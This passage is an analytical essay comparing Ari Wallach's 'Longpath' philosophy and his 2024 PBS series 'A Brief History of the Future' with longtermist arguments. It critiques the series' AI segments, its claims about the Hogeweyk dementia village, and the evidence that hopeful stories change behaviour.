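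Longpath is in one way more ambitious than longtermism, because it is meant to guide more of what people do. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two versions of longtermism. Under the minimal version, donors, policymakers and some people choosing careers should put more resources into reducing a few technological dangers. This might take less than 2 per cent of world output, and it doesn't cover everyday choices. Under the expansive version, which Greaves and Tarsney find much more speculative, effects on the far future should determine nearly every choice. Wallach is closer to the expansive version, because he thinks daily behaviour may matter for thousands of years. His view requires the effects of a family dinner to last, but nothing makes them permanent in the way that extinction is.

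### Ten million dollars

Suppose a donor can spend $10 million either on pandemic prevention or on ten years of better schooling and family support for 1,000 children in one town, at $1,000 per child per year. At Greaves and MacAskill's rates, the pandemic spending cuts the chance of extinction by about one in 55 billion. With 10¹⁸ future lives at stake, that is worth about 20 million lives. The spending on the children is worth 1,000 lives, even if each improved childhood counts as a life saved.

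Wallach would probably choose the children, because he believes that people pass on the way their parents treated them. His shorter horizon supports that choice, because it removes most of the longtermist case. His site describes a scope of up to five hundred years. At ten billion lives a century, that period contains 50 billion lives, and cutting the risk by one in 55 billion would save about one of them. Over five thousand years, it would save about nine. Preventing smaller pandemics would add to both figures.

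Spending on AI safety reverses the result again. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $10 million cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million, which is worth 5,000 lives over five centuries. A follower of Longpath who trusted that estimate would have trouble explaining why the 1,000 children should come first. Longpath has no rule for such trade-offs, so a donor who simply felt more for children she could visit would get no warning that her choice might save fewer lives.

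The longtermist answer also has a weakness, since the donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill consider the reliance on tiny probabilities one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, and concede that the probabilities may be too small for an individual donor to act on. They think the argument is stronger for a society spending billions.

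### People who would not otherwise exist

Derek Parfit set out a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government can conserve a resource or use it up. Using it up makes life pleasant for a while and worse two centuries later, though still worth living. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. The people living with the shortage can't say that conservation would have made them better off, because they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

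It is a serious problem for the idea of a great ancestor. A woman born into the shortage in 2226 would not exist without the decision that caused it. If she is glad to be alive, she has some reason to be grateful to the people who used up the resource. Picturing a great-grandchild doesn't solve this, because that child may exist under only one of the policies.

Wallach can avoid this problem by caring about whoever is alive in 2226 rather than particular descendants. His suggested telos, the flourishing of the species, already doesn't depend on who those people are. The Welsh commissioner likewise speaks for future generations without knowing who will belong to them. But if Wallach took this approach, the empty frame on his shelf would have to stand for strangers as much as for grandchildren.

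Longtermists who compare total welfare have no trouble preferring conservation. Extinction is a harder case, because if nobody is born, nobody is worse off. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people who see no value in adding happy lives may not consider preventing extinction a great benefit. They reply that work on AI would still matter, because it could improve the lives of the many beings who may exist either way.

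In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to question whether we have a duty to bring about an outcome just because it would be better. Greaves and MacAskill answer this kind of objection with the example of climate change. Climate policy also changes who is born, yet governments plainly ought to act. This is convincing evidence of some duty to whoever comes later, but it doesn't establish that the duty keeps growing with every extra trillion people.

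### Purpose without a blueprint

Wallach borrowed the word "protopia" from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, who thinks progress never reaches perfection, partly because solutions create new problems. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares protopianism to Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which means dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, arrives. Many huge problems would come at once, and people fixing them one by one might take short-term wins at the expense of the long term.

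Wallach makes the same complaint about sandbags. His remedy is telos, which gives small improvements a direction, but MacAskill also warns against aiming at an ideal society. Past utopias often look dystopian now, and he expects our descendants to find ours just as bad. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which people could reach an excellent future without yet knowing what it is. Viatopia might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and a wide range of options. These would help society much as a good education helps a teenager who hasn't chosen a career.

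The warning mostly doesn't apply to Wallach, because he leaves telos vague, but it does apply to anyone who specifies one. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to grow for up to two centuries. By 1990, Greaves and MacAskill note, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million. Franklin had wanted the funds to lend money to young married craftsmen who had served apprenticeships, but such borrowers became scarce long before the two centuries ended. The money was much more useful to later generations than the purpose he had chosen for it. Someone choosing a telos for people in 2226 would do well to let them change it.

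### Is this the most influential time?

Longtermists have a concept similar to Wallach's intertidal: the "time of perils", Carl Sagan's term for a period when technology has made extinction more likely and people haven't yet learned to control it. The time of perils is easier to date than the intertidal. If it began with nuclear weapons in 1945, it has already lasted more than five times as long as the 10 to 15 years Wallach expects the intertidal to last.

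Calling ours the most influential time of all is a bolder claim than calling it an intertidal, since there have been several intertidals but only one period can be the most influential. MacAskill expressed doubts about the claim in 2020, arguing that if humanity has a million centuries ahead, any particular one is very unlikely to be the most influential, and it takes strong evidence to overcome those odds. By January 2026, he was calling the transition to superintelligence the most consequential period in human history.

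Whether this is the hinge of history affects what people should do. If a later century will matter more, it may be better to save money for it, and Greaves and MacAskill discuss a national fund that would wait for the right opportunity. Peter Singer's work inspired effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew. In a passage that Alice Crary quotes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, he argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as good a bet as almost any if this is the hinge of history, and worthwhile if it isn't. Wallach could strengthen his case by saying the same of raising children well.

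### Which of Crary's objections reach Longpath?

Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, doesn't mention Wallach, and several of her objections don't apply to him. She rejects judging actions by adding up wellbeing from a detached viewpoint, which he never does. She is also angry that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. Wallach spent his Geneva meeting pressing officials about people climate change would displace.

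Crary's objection about institutions does apply to Wallach. She argues that longtermists leave harmful economic and political structures unexamined, which makes their ideas comfortable for rich supporters. Longpath Labs writes that better futures won't come from a politician. A chief executive could do every exercise in Wallach's book without changing how the company treats its workers. In his story of the lynching site, a man weeps and helps to dig. Crary would ask what institutions still owe the victims' descendants, and she counts the absence of reparations among the wrongs that social movements protest.

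A longtermist could reply that present suffering still matters even if the far future matters more. Greaves and MacAskill say that near-term benefits can be large, and they reject the idea that their argument would justify atrocities. Greaves and Tarsney list better education and better decision-making in powerful institutions as possible ways to reduce risk. So the theory allows political reform, although Crary doubts that its supporters are sincere about wanting it. She dismisses MacAskill's call for "systemic change" as empty because he follows it with advice to donate to effective charities.

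Wallach could give a similar reply, but he has less to support it. Longtermists can point to proposals for regulating dangerous technologies and funding pandemic preparedness, some with cost estimates. Longpath Labs' closest equivalents are its suggestions for official representatives of future generations and lower discount rates, but it hasn't worked out either in as much detail.

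## What the PBS series says about technology and AI

*A Brief History of the Future* ran on PBS on six Wednesday evenings, from 3 April to 8 May 2024. Wallach visits people and companies whose work he thinks later generations will be grateful for, including fusion scientists in California and a company near Albany that makes bacon from mycelium, the root-like part of a fungus. One episode deals with AI at some length, but Wallach explained his own views on it more fully in interviews promoting the series.

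### A studio for hopeful stories

Kathryn Murdoch, a philanthropist who had spent years working on climate change and democracy, was upset when her daughter told her there was no hope for the future. In Michigan Public's *Dystopias are so 2020*, an NPR report by Neda Ulaby, Murdoch recalls answering that intelligent people were working on the problems. Her daughter pointed to books, films and television shows, where the future was always a dystopia. Murdoch searched young adult fiction for a plausible hopeful future and found none without superheroes or dragons. She and Wallach set up Futurific Studios to tell protopian stories, and the series was its first production.

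Andrew Morgan wrote and directed the series. PBS's announcement, *A Brief History of the Future Set to Premiere April 3, 2024* (2023), lists the executive producers as Murdoch, Wallach, the philanthropist Wendy Schmidt and DreamCrew, the musician Drake's production company. It credits the Rosalind P. Walter Foundation and public television viewers with making the series possible. PBS also names the Hoveida Family Foundation as a supporter.

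The six episodes are:

- "Beyond the Now" introduces the case for thinking past one's own lifetime, beginning in Córdoba, where builders worked for centuries on a mosque that became a cathedral.
- "Chaos & Complexity" is about why so many people feel overwhelmed, and includes Boyan Slat, whose organisation catches plastic in 11 heavily polluted rivers.
- "Once Upon a Time" covers the way stories shape what people believe is possible.
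- "Human" is about what being human means as technology changes bodies and minds.
- "Together" deals with cooperation and with how changes in individuals reach their communities.
- "Tomorrows" encourages viewers to imagine the future on a larger scale and to see that they have some say in it.

### Inside "Human"

The fourth episode, *Human*, covers AI more than any other. It also features an intergenerational orchestra, a Zen priest and a death doula, who helps people prepare to die.

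Wallach's neighbour Douglas Rushkoff makes the series' sharpest criticism of technology. When he was a young hacker, an "exploit" was a weakness in a computer that let someone in to change the thermostat at the mall. Now, he says, people are telling software to find "exploits in us", meaning weaknesses in human psychology. A video app can do this without understanding anyone, by trying different clips, recording which ones keep a person watching, and showing more of those. Rushkoff adds that the software mines these weaknesses for its own purposes, but this understates the owners' responsibility. A company chose to maximise viewing time because it sells advertisements, and it could choose a different goal.

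Wallach then visits Cambridge University, where the designer Dani Clode has built the Third Thumb, a 3D-printed extra digit worn on the hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes, one for each of its two directions of movement. Wallach says it freaks him out a little, but within a minute or so he is picking things up with it. For a study of how the brain responds, he also follows prompts to move it while lying in an MRI scanner. Clode, who was running a seven-day training study, says nobody knows what a couple of years of use would do.

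In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Clode and colleagues reported an experiment in which 20 people trained with the thumb for five days. Afterwards, the patterns of brain activity for the individual fingers of the hand wearing it were less distinct. When the researchers scanned some of the participants again about a week later, the change had faded. This is reassuring about short-term use, but it doesn't answer Clode's question about years of use.

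The futurist Amy Webb compares synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, to the steam engine because she expects it to affect almost every industry. Her examples include car paint that repairs its own scratches and a computer that combines a chip with human brain cells. She warns about unintended consequences but doesn't describe any.

Later, Wallach asks what values people are giving to AI. PBS used this question to advertise the episode, but nobody on screen answers it. Webb instead says that Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, described a computer that might someday think just like humans. In her 1843 notes, however, Lovelace thought Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine might compose music, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

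Wallach's question had concrete answers by then. Developers pay people to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In May 2023 the AI company Anthropic published the principles it used in training its Claude models, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Viewers could have read those principles and disagreed with them. Ulaby mentions that the series also has stories about training AI on the best of humanity, which requires someone to decide what the best is.

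The musician Grimes comes closest to stating her values. She is pleased that AI will give everyone professional-quality tools, as home recording did when she started out. She also says that consciousness is sacred and that the most important task is to spread it beyond Earth. She wants to keep humans alive, but if "silicon-based life" makes the journey, she thinks that's just as good. Wallach responds in voice-over that he is excited, then returns to the futures people want for their children and grandchildren. He doesn't address how much Grimes, who would be content with heirs who aren't people, disagrees with his idea that a great ancestor leaves something to people who will be grateful for it.

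The last AI segment is in Brooklyn, where the art collective Ouchhh fed millions of paintings and lines of text into a computer and projected the patterns it produced onto the walls. In performances, a musician wears a headset that records six types of brainwave data, and changes in the data alter the colours and shapes. Wallach calls this humans and machines "collaborating in real time". The headset works more like a dimmer switch, since people decide in advance which signal controls which colour. The segment also leaves out whose paintings were used and whether the artists agreed.

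### Is AI code immortal?

Wallach made his main argument about AI on *Firing Line*, Margaret Hoover's PBS interview programme, two days after the premiere. He said the code people are writing for AI is "in many ways" immortal, so how they build it will dictate how societies run for decades, if not centuries. He argued that humanity has no telos for the technology, like a ship navigating without a destination. He therefore wants people who build AI systems to consider future generations as well as the next quarter's earnings. In Masters of Scale's *2024 is the most significant time in human history* (2024), a podcast interview with his friend Bob Safian, he said decisions made over the next five to ten years, or even five months, would set the course of the species for 200 to 300 years.

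Applied to AI models, this claim began to look wrong within weeks. On 13 May 2024, five days after the last episode aired, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, and less than a year later it removed the original GPT-4 from ChatGPT. Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are harder to remove. Meta released its Llama 3 models during the series' run, and it can't recall the copies people saved. But a saved model has little power over society if almost everyone has switched to a better one.

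Wallach's genetic example has a similar problem. He asked how doctors should genetically alter a cancer patient "who may go on to have kids", but gene therapies for cancer usually change immune cells or the tumour itself, and patients don't pass those changes on. His argument does fit germline editing, which he mentioned to Safian, because it alters eggs, sperm or embryos and so can affect every later generation.

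Wallach gave Hoover a much better example of something that lasts, though he didn't connect it to AI. Americans vote on a Tuesday because nineteenth-century voters needed time to travel to town by horse after church on Sunday. Congress fixed the day in 1845, and the law is still in place even though almost no one travels by horse now.

AI could leave the same kind of inheritance. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays. The hospital may replace the software six times in ten years, and by 2060 nobody will care which one it bought first. But if it also stops training junior radiologists, it will have no experienced ones to check the software in 2045. Hiring trainees then won't fix the problem quickly, because they will need years of practice and somebody to teach them.

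Advice framed in centuries is useful for the second decision because it can direct attention to whatever will be hard to undo, such as lost skills, long contracts, or a law that gives a company control of public records. It is nearly useless for the first decision. To choose the model that makes the fewest mistakes this year, or to respond when the software starts missing tumours, the hospital needs test results and somebody with the authority to switch the system off.

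Wallach moved towards this view in his January 2026 essay, where he no longer calls AI immortal. He compares it with the printing press and industrialisation, which changed values and institutions as well as tools. He also warns of "skill erosion" and of relying too heavily on algorithmic judgement. The essay is one of more than 200 responses that the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) gathered in what it calls a non-scientific canvassing of experts, so the collection is better evidence of Wallach's views than of expert opinion in general.

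The essay also describes AI as "compressing the time available for reflection". Wallach recommends slowing down through reflection, ritual and time in community. This may help one person make a better decision, but a company that pauses for six months while its competitors carry on may lose customers. A law requiring every developer to complete the same tests before release would remove that disadvantage. Wallach asks for boundaries around uses of AI that undermine dignity or agency, but gives no example of a use he would forbid. Relatives who wanted to give a lonely man with dementia a chatbot for company would struggle to tell from the essay whether they should.

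He made a bolder proposal to Safian. He complained that AI was serving "near term business interests within a small group of owners", and said he would like public AI infrastructure, "like a Manhattan Project, but for flourishing futures". Moments later he used J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran that project's Los Alamos laboratory, to warn against putting so much power in so few hands. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for someone with that worry, since it was secret and voters had no say in it. It also had a clear goal, building an atomic bomb, and its scientists could test whether they had met it. A public AI laboratory would need a much more precise goal than flourishing before anyone could say whether it had succeeded.

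### Rockets and moral progress

When Hoover asked whether Elon Musk was building cathedrals with his rockets, Wallach called them "a great example of cathedral thinking", whether or not one agrees with Musk. The rockets don't fit the term very well, because Musk hopes to see the result himself and has said he would like to die on Mars. A self-sufficient city there would fit better.

Even a real cathedral project can have a bad purpose. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, wanted Nazi monuments to leave impressive ruins a thousand years later, and planning that far ahead doesn't count in his favour. Wallach does ask the necessary question, "to what end?", but only after praising the rockets.

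Hoover gave one possible answer, that Mars is a contingency plan in case humanity destroys itself on Earth. The plan works only once a colony can make its own medicines, spare parts and computer chips. Until then, a disaster that stopped the supply ships would kill the colonists too. Someone who cares about survival would have to compare decades of spending on Mars with what the same money could do against pandemics or nuclear war. Wallach said people can "walk and chew gum at the same time", which is fair if the budgets are separate but doesn't help anyone who has to split a single budget between Mars and Earth.

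He then asked what kind of humanity would be exported to Mars, and said society should spend as much on moral progress as on software and hardware. How radical that is depends on what counts as moral progress. The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $5 trillion on information technology in 2024. Education also costs several trillion dollars a year, so if schools count, the world may already be close to his target. If he means only work like teaching empathy, meeting the target would require an enormous new programme, and he didn't say who would run it.

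### The dementia village

Hogeweyk, the Dutch dementia village that also appears in the book, is one of Wallach's favourite places in the series and his best example of progress that doesn't depend on new technology. Residents live about seven to a house and help to cook. He told Hoover that the village had found that residents' need for anti-anxiety or antidepressant drugs fell by 80 per cent. In PBS's *Mushroom Leather? 3D-Printed Homes on Mars?* (2024), an interview with Hari Sreenivasan, he said residents needed 80 to 85 per cent less medication for depression. The series episode refers only to "greatly reducing" dependency on medication.

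Apolitical's *Partnership gives Dutch dementia patients alternative reality* gives a much lower figure, a 42 per cent fall in prescription drug use since the conversion from a traditional care home. Both figures could be right, because Apolitical's covers all prescriptions and Wallach's only some psychiatric drugs. But Wallach cites no study for his, and the independent evidence is weak. Canada's health technology agency, CADTH (2019), found no comprehensive assessments of dementia villages, although it found published support for many of their features, such as small households and easy access to gardens.

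Later research may not have filled the gap. *Evaluating the Impact of the UK's First Day Center Dementia Village* is a qualitative study, and *Navigating new pathways* is about Norwegian staff's experiences of moving to the model. Such studies can show what people value about a village, but they can't establish an 80 per cent fall in drug use. In The Lovepost's *The Hogeweyk village*, an interview with Hogeweyk's co-founder Jannette Spiering, the interviewer mentions research pointing to less use of pacifying drugs. The interviewer also cites Kristina Carvalho, a health policy analyst at Boston University, who has written that nobody yet knows whether dementia villages work.

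Even if antipsychotic prescribing fell sharply at Hogeweyk, the cause would be uncertain. CADTH reports that several places have cut inappropriate antipsychotic prescriptions in ordinary care homes, and that extra staff, training and policy changes help. To find out what the village adds, researchers would have to compare it with conventional homes that made those changes over the same years.

Wallach told Sreenivasan that sometimes the technology is "just the mindset shift". Hogeweyk's founders did think differently about dementia, but they also had money and staff. CADTH describes a team of six to eight employees for each household, a government-owned operator, and funding from the national social security system. Wallach also contrasts Hogeweyk with the locked wards of American hospitals, but Spiering concedes that most Hogeweyk residents are "still locked into the neighbourhood". A change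 in Dutch law now lets some leave on their own, but she says that segregation will end only when the streets outside are safe and the neighbours know how to help.

### Optimism, donors and evidence

*Beyond the Now*, a review on the environmental site Earth.com, welcomed the series as a fresh perspective amid gloom. Wallach described the series to EcoWatch as a "corrective intervention", and said that moving forward need not mean "pollyannish rainbows and unicorns". He argues that people hear plenty about what could go wrong, so somebody should show what it looks like when things go right.

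The series has a reasonable purpose, but viewers also need to know how often such projects succeed. EcoWatch's interviewer, Craig Thompson, asked Wallach whether the mycelium company could grow to a meaningful size. Wallach pointed to oil, which went from a few derricks to a petrol station on every corner in about a century. Oil is one of the most successful products in history, so its example shows only that such growth is possible. Bolt Threads, which made a mycelium leather with backing from Adidas and Stella McCartney, is a closer comparison. The company halted production in 2023, the year before the series aired, after struggling to raise money.

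Ulaby also asked Murdoch whether PBS viewers were already receptive to the message and whether a show on Fox might do more good. Murdoch replied that PBS has a bipartisan audience, nearly half of which identified as conservative in 2017. But conservatives who choose to watch a PBS documentary about the future may be receptive too.

None of these interviewers asked whether donors had influenced the series, though they had reason to. Wendy Schmidt's husband, Eric, was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and has invested heavily in technology since. A Schmidt fund and the Walter Foundation also help to pay for *Firing Line*, so Wallach was promoting the series on a programme that shared some of its backers. "Human" names no AI company, even when Rushkoff describes manipulative software. But Rushkoff's criticism stayed in, and a technology investor would be unlikely to ask Wallach to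 complain, as he did to Safian, about AI's "small group of owners". Wendy Schmidt explained her involvement by saying that people can create a better future "only if we can envision it".

Murdoch and Wallach both rely on the idea that hopeful stories change what people do. Futurific's comics are based on the same idea, though they also include disaster. In Mark Russell's *Polis*, which Bleeding Cool announced for 2025, the hopeful place is a floating city of refugees. Murdoch co-wrote a later comic, *Gaya*.

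Research on climate messages offers limited support. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues found that reading short stories about climate change slightly shifted people's beliefs and attitudes, but the shifts had largely disappeared a month later. In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of climate change information the most, by 12 per cent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, an exercise close to Wallach's own, increased support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6 per cent. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that paid for real tree planting. None of the interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less.
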